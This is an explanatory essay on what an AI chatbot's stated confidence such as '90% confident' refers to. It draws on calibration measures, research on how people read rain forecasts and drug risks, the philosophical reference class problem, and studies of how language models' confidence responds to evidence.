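# What "90% confident" refers to when an AI system says it

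## What does "90% confident" leave unsaid?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, that an AI system attaches to its output. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write a score into their answers, such as "90% confident", which is called a stated confidence. Other software computes a score separately and displays it beside the answer. Both kinds of score are meant to help readers decide how far to rely on the answer, but they can do so only if readers know what the number measures.

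Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a newly prescribed medicine. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people, found that 22% of US adults use chatbots to get health information about treatments. The chatbot replies with ten claims, each a single statement that someone can check separately. They cover what the medicine treats, the usual dose, the maximum daily dose, whether to take it with food, how soon it works, a common side effect, a rare and serious side effect, a drug that must not be taken with it, what to do after a missed dose, and how to store it. Below the ten claims, the chatbot adds one line, "90% confident".

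That line has at least eight possible meanings.

| Reading | What it would mean for the medicine answer |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | There is a 90% probability that all ten claims are true. |
| Each claim | Each of the ten claims has a 90% probability of being true. |
| Share of the answer | Nine of the ten claims are true and one is false. |
| Repeated attempts | If the user asked the same question many times, the model would answer it rightly nine times in ten. |
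| Similar answers | Of the chatbot's answers of this kind that carry a 90% mark, 90% are right. |
| Test result | The model got 90% of the questions right in some test. |
| Familiarity | The answer closely resembles the data from which the model learned. |
| Support | Sources agree with the answer, or somebody has checked it. |

Warren, Eser and colleagues found in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) that chatbot users hold several of these readings. One interviewee thought a confidence mark could show "how much research I should put in myself", but that amount depends on the reading.

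If the 90% applies to the whole answer, there is a one in ten chance that the answer contains a mistake, and a user might reasonably check only the maximum dose and the dangerous combination. If it means that 90% of the answer is correct, the answer certainly contains a mistake. That mistake could be the maximum dose, and the number doesn't show where it is, so the user has to check every claim that could do harm. If the 90% applies to each claim, the user should expect one false claim on average, but there may be none or three.

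A user who thinks the number describes repeated attempts could ask again and compare the answers, though a model can repeat the same error. A test result is useful here if the test included questions about medicines. If the number reflects familiarity, that is no reason to check less, because popular myths about medicines are familiar too. If it means that sources agree, the user could start by opening them.

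### Target event and reference class

The "90% confident" line under the medicine answer leaves out two things, neither of which determines the other. The first is the target event, which is what has to be true for the output to count as right, such as "every claim in this answer is true". The second is the reference class, which is the set of cases used to calculate the probability, such as all answers about drug doses marked 90%.

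Even if the chatbot's maker rewrites the line as "90% probability that every claim in this answer is true", it leaves open which set of answers the figure is based on. Suppose 1,000 answers have carried this line, and 900 of them were entirely true. Of the 1,000, 100 were about medicines, and 70 of those were entirely true. Of the 100 about medicines, 40 gave a maximum dose, and 38 of those were entirely true. The user's answer belongs to all three sets, whose shares of entirely true answers are 90%, 70% and 95%. All three figures are correct, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

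Even when the reference class is fixed, a 90% figure can leave unclear how many answers were entirely true. Suppose the line reads "90% right in our test of 100 medicine answers", where each answer made ten claims and the testers found 900 of the 1,000 claims true. If each answer contained one false claim, no answer was entirely true, but if all 100 false claims were in the same ten answers, the other 90 were entirely true.

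Whether a probability needs both a target event and a reference class depends on what one takes a probability to be. Probabilities run from 0, for what cannot happen, to 1, for what is certain. People who treat a probability as a frequency mean a share of cases, so they need both. On the subjective account, one of several competing accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a probability is a person's degree of belief. A classic way to measure it is by bets. A person who believes something to degree 0.9 regards 90 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it is true. The ticket needs a target event to determine when it pays, but it doesn't need a reference class.

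In a multiple-choice exam, it is easy to say what the probability refers to, which is whether the chosen letter is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions with four options and asked each time for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a pure guess. An answer with ten claims has no single letter to check, so somebody has to decide what each probability should cover. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish scores for a claim, a sentence and a whole passage, and choose to score sentences. They point out that methods that give one score for an entire response do not carry over naturally to the parts of a long one. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) requires the model to give a separate number for each claim.

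One commercial product combines two rows of the table. Google sells developers a tool that compares an answer with a set of reference texts. Its documentation, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, describes a support score from 0 to 1 that loosely approximates the fraction of claims the texts support. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model writes its answer from documents fetched by a search.) The tool treats each sentence as one claim, and the whole claim has to be right, so a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gives the wrong founding year counts as unsupported. In one of the documentation's examples, an answer with two sentences, only one of them supported, gets 0.54. A score of 0.9 would mean that the developer's texts support roughly nine tenths of the claims in the medicine answer. If those texts are out of date, the answer can score high and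 still give the wrong dose. The tool can also score each claim separately, which shows the user where to look.

The reference class is also a choice, and a model's training can set it without the stated number showing what it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. That seems a fair account of a model without special training, but developers can train a model on its own record. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write phrases such as "90% confidence" after its answers to arithmetic questions. The target confidence for each training question was the model's measured accuracy on that type of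 question, so the number attached to a single answer describes the whole type. They acknowledge an odd result, which is that the correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low number because the model gets most multiplications of two-digit numbers wrong.

The repeated-attempts reading differs from the others because chatbots choose their tokens partly at random. A chatbot asked the same question twice can give the right maximum dose the first time and a wrong one a minute later. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes response-level confidence, the probability that the one answer shown is right, from question-level confidence, the share of right answers the model would give to the same question over an unlimited number of attempts. A model that would be right in nine attempts out of ten may still show the user a wrong answer.

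Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that it takes an extra assumption to treat that spread of answers as what the model believes, since the spread comes from the random choice of tokens and not from uncertainty about the world. Token probabilities measure something else again, which is how likely a certain word is to come next. As Lin and colleagues explain, a claim can have many wordings, and each wording can be improbable even when the claim is not. For example, "take it with food" and "take it during a meal" give the same advice, but the probability is split between them.

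### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the outputs with a 90% mark, 90% are right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test made of very hard academic questions, illustrates the idea with a model that achieves 50% accuracy on the questions where its stated confidence is 50%. As a formula:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The upright bar means "given that", so the formula means that a fraction p of the outputs with confidence p are correct. "Correct" is the target event, which somebody has to define before anyone can count correct outputs.

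Checking calibration requires questions with known answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes grouping the items by confidence, then comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 test questions and uses only three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% | none |
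| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 20 points overconfident |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points underconfident |

The 90% answers are right as often as stated, but the other two groups are each off by 20 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group: (20 × 0 + 10 × 20 + 10 × 20) / 40 = 10 percentage points. Matta and colleagues use a variant that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average, so that large gaps count for more. Here it comes to about 14 points.

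Real systems give many different confidence scores, and few answers share exactly the same one, so researchers group answers with similar scores into bins. The measured calibration error depends on how they choose the bins. If the 50% and 70% answers above go into one bin, its average confidence is 60%, and 12 of its 20 answers (60%) are right. The calibration error drops from 10 points to zero, even though the chatbot has not changed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and warn that their figures are sensitive to this choice. Matta and colleagues use twenty. Lin and colleagues put an equal number of answers into each bin so that no bin is nearly empty.

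Luck can also distort the results in small bins. If answers marked 90% confident were right only 80% of the time, a sample of 20 would still contain 18 or more right answers about one time in five.

Perfectly calibrated confidence scores can also be useless. Matta and colleagues give the example of a score that never changes. The chatbot above got 30 of its 40 answers right, so if it had put "75% confident" under every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but a user would have no idea which ten to distrust. The Brier score, the main measure in *ConfidenceBench*, partly reflects this problem and needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The constant 75% gets 0.1875. The three uneven marks get 0.18, slightly better despite their 10-point calibration error, because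 they give some information about which answers are wrong.

Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a score together with a set of questions, not of the score alone. In a set containing only wrong answers, every score above zero is too high. Scores that match accuracy on average can also fail to match it within a group, such as medicine questions. If the 40 test questions were all about geography, the user with the new prescription can infer very little from the 18 right answers out of 20.

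## What happens when people hear a probability with no reference class?

Doctors and weather forecasters gave the public percentages without a reference class long before chatbots did, and psychologists have studied how listeners interpret them.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (2001) a psychiatrist who used to warn depressed patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, such as impotence or loss of desire. Many became anxious. The psychiatrist then started telling patients instead that three to five of every ten people on the drug had such a problem, and they worried less about taking it. After making this change, the psychiatrist asked patients how they had understood the original warning. Many had thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

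If the percentage counts patients, at least half of them will have no sexual problem, and a hopeful patient can expect to be in that half. If it counts sexual encounters, every patient will have the problem in some of them. The psychiatrist's sentence fits both readings. The psychiatrist, who saw many patients, took the percentage to count patients, while each patient took it to count their own encounters. The misunderstanding lasted for years because nobody had a reason to ask about it.

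The story does not include a count of the patients who misunderstood, but Gigerenzer and Galesic tested the psychiatrist's original sentence on 190 adults in Berlin in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* (2012). Among those aged 18 to 35, about three quarters took it to mean a share of patients, as the psychiatrist intended, and fewer than a tenth took it to mean a share of encounters. Among those aged 60 to 77, about a third chose each. Others thought that sex would be 30–50% less enjoyable. Age mattered much more than skill with numbers. Gigerenzer and Galesic conclude that skill made almost no difference, although among the younger adults 78% of the more skilled chose the psychiatrist's meaning, compared with 65% of the less skilled.

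Official health advice can also omit the reference class. A woman who reads that condoms are 85–98% effective could take the remaining 2–15% to refer to sexual acts, women, condoms, or men who don't know how to use them.

### A 30% chance of rain

The best-known test of such readings used a weather forecast. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three interpretations:

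- rain in 30% of the region
- rain for 30% of the time
- rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow

Meteorologists mean that at least a minimum amount of rain, such as 0.2 millimetres, falls on three out of ten days that follow conditions like today's. On that reading tomorrow may stay dry, whereas on the other two it will certainly rain.

About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, about a quarter chose time, and a few chose region. In the European cities, only a fifth to a third chose days, and time was the most common choice. Each person also said which interpretation was least appropriate, and days was the most common answer in all four European cities. One respondent in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

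Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. The media had reported rain probabilities since 1965 in New York, since 1975 in Amsterdam and since the late 1980s in Berlin, but did not report them in Athens. Apart from New York, people in cities with a longer history of these forecasts were not more likely to choose "days". Individuals who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.2, where 1 would be perfect). Every dry day after a 30% forecast is evidence against the time reading, but few people seem to have drawn that conclusion.

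Many people who explained the forecast in their own words just restated it, for example as a 3 in 10 chance. Several in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. This resembles the idea that an AI system's 90% measures agreement among sources. A woman in Berlin pictured 100 clouds, 30 of them black. A woman in Amsterdam thought the number gave the amount of rain. A woman in Athens came close to the meteorologists' meaning by imagining 100 lives, in 30 of which it would rain tomorrow. Many said they felt they knew what the number meant but couldn't explain it.

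These differences had little effect on what people said they would do. The researchers asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for those who chose days, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. This order makes sense, because someone who thinks rain is certain has more reason to carry an umbrella. But the largest gap is about five percentage points, and with a 30% forecast the average person in every group would leave the umbrella at home. People make this low-stakes decision often, so they may have learned at which percentages they tend to get wet without learning what the percentages refer to, but someone deciding about a new medicine has had no such practice.

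An earlier survey suggested a different source of confusion. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980), Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, what a 30% rain forecast means. Only 39% chose the official meaning, a 30% chance of rain at any one point, such as the respondent's house. Another 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. These two probabilities can differ widely. If showers come on 60 of 100 days and always wet half the area, it rains somewhere on 60 days but at a typical house on only 30.

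Of the same people, 90% correctly interpreted the probability in a forecast of 80%. When the forecast instead said that precipitation was "likely", only 28% understood that it referred to a particular point. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understand the probability but misunderstand the event, so removing the numbers would not help.

Murphy and colleagues blamed an unclear target event, while Gigerenzer and colleagues blamed a missing reference class. The answer options partly determined what each survey could find. The 2005 options did not separate rain at one's house from rain anywhere in the region, and the two popular options in Oregon both repeated "a 30% chance" without naming a set of days. Both explanations can be right, since the usual forecast specifies neither the exact event nor the reference class. Murphy and another colleague had also argued that a forecast can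 express a fair bet on tomorrow alone, with no class of similar days. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that people still measure a forecaster's accuracy over many days.

*Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) reports that the standard meaning was still unpopular in Germany in January 2017. In a representative sample of 1,004 people, only 23% chose "days with this forecast", and 47% chose a share of the area. Even among 144 experts at the German weather service, 21% chose the area. People who read a 30% forecast as a share of the area will think it was wrong whenever the whole region stays dry, though a dry day is more likely than a wet one.

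Some of the apparent confusion may come from the surveys' wording. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) argues that people avoid "days like tomorrow" because the phrase is hard to understand. When 92 Americans rated the interpretations, 34% found the "days" wording absolutely incomprehensible. In a second study, with 114 people, the correct option was instead that rain would fall according to 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", a set of computer simulations. Of those who picked a listed interpretation, 67% chose this one, compared with 53% who had chosen the "days" wording in an earlier study.

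That improvement may be partly illusory, because in a pilot test 29% of people took the new wording to mean a percentage of forecasters. The results also depend on how the question is phrased. In another American survey that the article cites, 29% chose the "days" option in one question and 19% chose it in a reworded one, but only 7% chose it both times. The exact share of people who "understand" a forecast is therefore unreliable, but listeners disagreed about the meaning in every one of these surveys.

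### One case or many

People also give different numbers when they judge a single case than when they judge many. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked clinicians to assess the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. In Gigerenzer's account of the study, one group judged the probability that a patient, "Mr Jones", would commit a violent act, and another judged how many of 100 people like him would. When the probability was around 30%, the count was around 20 in 100.

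Gigerenzer argues that this isn't necessarily a reasoning error, because the question about Mr Jones allows more than one reference class. A clinician could imagine releasing Mr Jones on 100 weekends, or releasing 100 men like him on one weekend. If 20 of the 100 men were violent every weekend and the other 80 never were, the probability would be 20% across the men but either 100% or 0% across Mr Jones's weekends.

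Another explanation, from Slovic and colleagues, is that frequencies evoke more frightening images. They also found that a patient seemed more dangerous when the risk was given as "2 out of 10" than as "20%". According to the research summary in *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". If 20 in 100 feels as dangerous as 30%, clinicians with the same level of worry will give a lower number as a count than as a probability, so the images can explain both the lower counts and the stronger reactions. Gigerenzer's argument explains why the numbers might differ, but not why the count should be lower.

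Switching to a frequency calmed the psychiatrist's Prozac patients but made the clinicians more worried. A frequency may be clearer, but it still affects listeners' emotions, and the effect depends on whether they picture other people with a side effect or a series of attacks.

An experiment on general knowledge is closer to what an AI system does when it rates its own answers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students 350 questions with two options each. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

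Fifty questions, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first, came from an earlier general-knowledge test. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. They covered every pair from a random sample of 25 cities, so nobody had selected them for being tricky.

| | General-knowledge questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in an answer | 66.7% | 70.8% |
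| Answers that were right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Right answers per 50 | about 26 | about 36 |
| Students' estimate per 50 | about 25 | about 27 |

The students were overconfident about individual answers to the general-knowledge questions but nearly right about how many they had answered correctly. On the city pairs, their average confidence was almost exactly right, but they underestimated their number of correct answers by about nine.

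Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a change of reference class. To compare two cities, a student looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top league. The student's confidence reflects how often that clue works for German cities in general. The football clue pointed to the larger city in 91% of the pairs where it applied. Such clues work as expected on random pairs, but quiz writers favor questions on which clues mislead. Most people wrongly think New York is farther north than Rome, for instance. When students estimate how many answers they got right, they think of earlier quizzes instead of cities, so their estimate is about right for another tricky quiz but too low for random pairs.

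The students' confidence in individual answers differed from how often they thought they were right. At the end, they estimated what share of their answers at each confidence level was right. For answers they had marked 81–90% confident, they guessed 73%, close to the actual 75%. A second experiment, with 97 new students, tested whether an explanation would remove this gap. The students were told, in speech and in writing, that X% of the answers marked X% should be right, but their confidence still differed from their estimated totals.

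Other psychologists disputed what the results meant. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky accepted that confidence in single answers differs from estimates of the total. They credited an earlier researcher, May, with reporting this first, in a passage quoted in Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues argued in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996) that selecting questions at random does not eliminate overconfidence.

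Difficulty is another possible explanation, since the random city questions were much easier than the general-knowledge ones. When the 1991 researchers picked 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge set, the overconfidence returned. This shows that the topic was not responsible, but it doesn't separate the effect of tricky selection from that of difficulty. In 2001 Gigerenzer answered by citing other researchers' review of 130 studies. The reviewers found that overconfidence disappeared across the 35 studies that used random sampling, and that difficulty could not explain this.

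The results also give reason to doubt that people are good at estimating totals. Between the general-knowledge questions and the other set, the students' estimates rose only from about 25 to about 27, while the number of right answers rose from 26 to 36. They may have done well on the general-knowledge questions partly because their score was close to half. Gigerenzer, in *How I Got Started* (2014), recalls that the estimated frequencies "were as accurate as they could be", but that is true only of the general-knowledge questions. The finding that the two ways of asking gave different answers is more secure. In both sets, average confidence was 16 to 18 percentage points higher than the students' estimated share of right answers.

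### Naming the class

Gigerenzer and colleagues propose stating the reference class along with the probability. In their suggested forecast, a 30% chance of rain comes with the explanation that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction. They also include a note that the 30% does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. The psychiatrist did something similar by counting patients in the new sentence.

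This change is easy to make and rules out several misreadings, but the suggested forecast still leaves unclear whether the trace of rain will fall at the listener's house or just somewhere in the area, which is the confusion Murphy and colleagues found in Oregon. A more complete version would be "On three out of ten days with this forecast, at least a trace of rain falls at any given place in the area."

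Explanations can also make matters worse. In 2002 the Dutch weather service's website said that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but it also matched 30–70% with rain "in some places". Some Italian websites warned readers that the percentage was not a share of the time or the region, but the answers in Milan suggest the warnings had little effect.

The 2005 survey did not test the proposed wording. According to *Not as gloomy as we thought*, similar efforts to clarify the reference class of rain forecasts have improved understanding only slightly, if at all. Gigerenzer and Galesic themselves say that naming the class is necessary but not sufficient, because some patients misinterpret a risk even when given the class. They cite a study of how women understood their lifetime risks after genetic testing.

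## Can a probability belong to a single answer?

Stating the reference class helps the listener, but the speaker still has to choose one, and every case belongs to many. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who took probabilities to be frequencies, made the same point in 1949. A well-known example is the probability that John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), will live to 61. Records of 50-year-old Englishmen give one figure, and records of people with consumption give a lower one.

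The gatecrasher case, invented by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen in 1977, shows how far apart the figures can be. Most of the people watching a rodeo got in without paying, there were no tickets, and the question is whether a spectator called Alfred paid. In Bolinger's version, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Alfred is a Canadian and a former boy scout.

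| Group that includes Alfred | Share who failed to pay |
|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 99% |
| Canadians at the rodeo | 33% |
| Former boy scouts at the rodeo | 10% |

A civil court that fined everyone who more likely than not sneaked in would fine Alfred if it judged him as a spectator, but not if it judged him as a Canadian or a former scout. Bolinger thinks a court shouldn't fine him on statistics alone, even in a simpler version of the case where 25 of 500 spectators paid and the only figure is a 95% chance that he sneaked in.

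### The narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable data. That rules out the 99%, because the Canadians and the scouts are both smaller groups within the crowd. But neither group contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine whether to use 33% or 10%. Canadian former scouts would be a narrower class, but Alfred is the only one, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out.

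The two percentages don't determine the missing figure either. At a bigger rodeo with ten Canadian former scouts, all ten might have paid, or none, without any change to the 33% and the 10%. Reichenbach thought we should draw no conclusion in such cases until we have data on the overlap.

Narrowing the class also leaves fewer records to estimate from. Roth and Tolbert give the example of an insurer who wants to know how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. Nobody in the insurer's records is identical to Alice, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her and decide which differences to ignore. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed stopping at a class that no further division would split into groups with different frequencies. No finite set of records can confirm that a class meets this condition, since there is always another division to try.

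Thorn (2017) argues in *On the preference for more specific reference classes* that good data on a wide class often allow a precise estimate for a narrower class inside it. This helps when there is one wide class to start from, but Alfred belongs to two that give different estimates.

Sometimes other knowledge settles which group to use. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so clothing was a much better guide than race to who was an attendant. Nobody has comparable knowledge about how scouts and Canadians behave at rodeos. Chatbot users, similarly, rarely know which features of a question make a wrong answer likely.

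Alfred's problem can also arise with the medicine answer from the first section. In that example, 95% of the earlier answers that gave a maximum dose were entirely true. Suppose the record also has 30 answers about newly approved drugs, half of them entirely true and none giving a maximum dose. If the user asks for the maximum dose of a newly approved drug, the record supports both 95% and 50% for the answer, and it has no earlier answers that gave a maximum dose for such a drug.

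### Confidence without a class

Gigerenzer blamed the Prozac misunderstanding on the use of a single-event probability, which by definition leaves the reference class unclear. In the same issue of *Cognition*, Vranas (2001, *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*) agrees that the psychiatrist and the patients misunderstood each other, but denies that this shows anything wrong with the idea of a single-case probability. According to Vranas, chances and degrees of confidence, unlike frequencies, do not need a reference class.

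A chance is a fact about one patient rather than about a group. Suppose every patient has a bodily mechanism that causes a sexual problem when triggered, and Prozac has a 30–50% chance of triggering it. Now suppose instead that three to five patients in ten have a mechanism that Prozac always triggers, and the rest have none. A psychiatrist would see about the same number of affected patients in both cases, but in the second, each patient's chance of a problem is either 0 or 100%.

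The psychiatrist could also mean "I am 30–50% confident that you will develop a sexual problem." This describes the psychiatrist's attitude to one patient. The psychiatrist would normally have statistics to support it, but Vranas points out that the sentence makes sense even if the number is a guess.

Gigerenzer writes that degrees of belief, propensities (another word for chances) and frequencies each have virtues and vices, and that "there is no winner", so he does not insist that all probabilities are frequencies. The disagreement is instead about how to judge a stated confidence.

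A chatbot's "90% confident" has the same form as the psychiatrist's sentence, and Vranas seems right that such a sentence can be clear without a reference class, but it is much harder to check without one. A wrong answer doesn't refute the 90%, which allowed for a 10% chance of error. If the answer is right, a confidence of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, 60% gets 0.16, and 100% gets a perfect 0, so a chatbot that always claims certainty beats a careful one on that answer. To find out which chatbot deserves more trust, someone has to collect other answers, which means deciding which ones to include.

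The same issue comes up in their argument about surgeons. Gigerenzer holds that people need not be calibrated on every set of questions, because a set of trick questions will make almost anyone look overconfident. Vranas asks whether Gigerenzer would really be indifferent between a calibrated surgeon and an overconfident one if both said that recovery was almost certain. The objection still applies if the second surgeon is overconfident only about patients whose recovery looks certain but is in fact unlikely.

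Gigerenzer replied privately that a surgeon who is calibrated over all patients will usually be overconfident about some of them and underconfident about others. For example, a surgeon who gives each of 100 patients a 90% probability of recovery is calibrated overall if 90 recover. But if those 90 are 49 of the 50 younger patients and 41 of the 50 older ones, the recovery rates are 98% and 82%, so 90% was too low for the younger patients and too high for the older ones. Vranas accepts the point but still thinks surgeons ought to be roughly calibrated on "certain large sets of patients".

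Those sets are reference classes. An older patient would want the surgeon to be calibrated on older patients, while the surgeon's employer might care only about calibration overall. Vranas himself says no rule could require a person's confidence to equal "the" matching frequency, because no unique class determines that frequency. So checking a degree of confidence requires a reference class, although the confidence itself may not.

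### Is the problem avoidable?

Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as a reason to reject frequency theories. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects rival theories, except those with too little content to be useful as a guide.

Degrees of belief show why. One theory lets people believe anything to any degree, as long as their numbers obey the rules of probability, so someone who is 90% confident that Alfred paid must be 10% confident that he did not. This avoids the reference class problem, but it also permits two people with the same evidence to hold 90% and 10%, and gives nobody else a reason to act on either number. A guess by Vranas's psychiatrist would be like this. A stricter theory also requires beliefs to fit the evidence, but the believer has to decide how much weight to give the figures for spectators,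 Canadians and scouts, which brings back the reference class problem. Chances raise a similar question, because the chance that Prozac triggers a mechanism could depend on the dose and the patient's age. Anyone who states that chance has to say what they are holding fixed.

Hájek distinguishes the metaphysical problem of what Alfred's probability really is from the epistemological problem of which probability someone should act on. His solution to the metaphysical problem is that a probability always relates an event to a condition. Alfred's probability is 99% given that he was at the rodeo and 10% given that he is a former scout, and these figures don't conflict. On this view, "90% confident" is incomplete without a condition, just as "Alfred is taller" is incomplete without someone to compare him to. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

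Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns those into a number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably looked up what share of women with her genetic mutation develop the disease. Other doctors might have used other features, or a different table for the same features. Höltgen thinks Jolie was right to regard the 87% as her own risk, though it depended on a model and was not an objective fact the doctors had discovered.

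People should then choose a method by asking which cases they need it to be calibrated on. Höltgen uses a broad definition of calibration, which is that the predictions for a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = number of the n events that occur

Ten claims marked 90% add up to nine, so nine of them should be true.

Which set of forecasts needs to be calibrated depends on the decision. Suppose that getting wet is three times as bad for someone as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If the chance of rain is p, the expected harm is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above 25%. Over many days, the total harm will match the expected total if the forecasts above 25% are calibrated as a group and those below 25% are too, whether or not the forecast for any particular day was "correct".

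A good record also gives some reason to trust the next prediction. Höltgen calculates that if a method's predictions are off by 20 percentage points on average, they would appear to be off by less than 5 points in at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 cases. This is reassuring only if the next case comes from the same population as the sample.

The argument refutes the idea that one reference class is the correct one. It turns Hájek's epistemological problem into a choice of method, which chatbot users are badly placed to make. The developer has already picked the method, and users can't tell from the "90% confident" line what it is or which cases it works on. Höltgen also accepts that the reasoning is weaker for someone who makes only a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, and suggests more caution there. A user who wants to know the maximum dose of a medicine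 is closer to that situation than to deciding each day for a year whether to take an umbrella.

### Answers that are already true or false

Unlike tomorrow's rain, the maximum dose of a medicine is already settled and printed in its leaflet. The chatbot's claim about the dose is true or false before the user reads it, just as Alfred has either paid or not. The 90% therefore expresses missing information, since nothing about the dose is undecided. Höltgen's account covers such cases because a prediction does not have to be about the future, as long as the method has no access to the outcome.

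The right number therefore depends on who is judging. A pharmacist who knows the dose would give the claim 0% or 100%. The developer, who has only the record of similar answers, might say 95%, and a user who knows only the chatbot's reputation might say 70%. None of them is necessarily mistaken. If the user then reads the dose in the leaflet, the user's 70% becomes 0% or 100%, although the medicine has not changed.

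It also rules out a chance in Vranas's sense, because the chance of something already settled is either 0 or 100%. Before the chatbot replies, there is something like a chance that it will get the dose right, but that is question-level confidence and doesn't describe the answer on the screen.

### Does a language model have a degree of belief?

The chatbot's statement can work like the psychiatrist's "I am 30–50% confident" only if the chatbot has a degree of confidence to report. A language model can write the words without having any such confidence. Höltgen's account doesn't require it, since a simple machine can take measurements, compute probabilities and act on them without believing anything.

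People's degrees of belief rise and fall with evidence and influence how people act. Experiments can test whether a model's confidence does the same, even if they can't show whether the model believes anything in a fuller sense.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested the effect of evidence on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They asked questions with and without an accompanying passage and had the model state its confidence in its answer. A rational believer should become more confident after reading support for a belief, less confident after reading evidence against it, and neither after reading something irrelevant. The irrelevant passages were evidence for other questions in the same collection. On 200 science questions, GPT-4o gave these results:

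| Passage | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |

The supporting passages raised confidence and the conflicting ones lowered it, as they should. The irrelevant passages should have had no effect, but they lowered confidence slightly more than the conflicting ones did. Confidence stayed closer to its original level when Kim and colleagues took the irrelevant passages from a completely different field, so the models may have had trouble identifying irrelevant passages on a similar topic.

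GPT-3.5 did worse on arithmetic problems. With conflicting passages, its average confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% while its share of right answers fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model was rating whatever answer it had just given, and the passage could change that answer. If it accepted a false explanation, switched to the false answer and became surer of it, it was responding to evidence, though too trustingly, even if the result looks like the opposite of what a believer should do. Kim and colleagues say their results don't settle whether language models have beliefs. They also didn't test people, who might not follow the rules perfectly either.

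In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's confidence affects its actions. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence in two ways. The first used the probability of the chosen option's token, adjusted on a separate set of questions to match accuracy better. For the second, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

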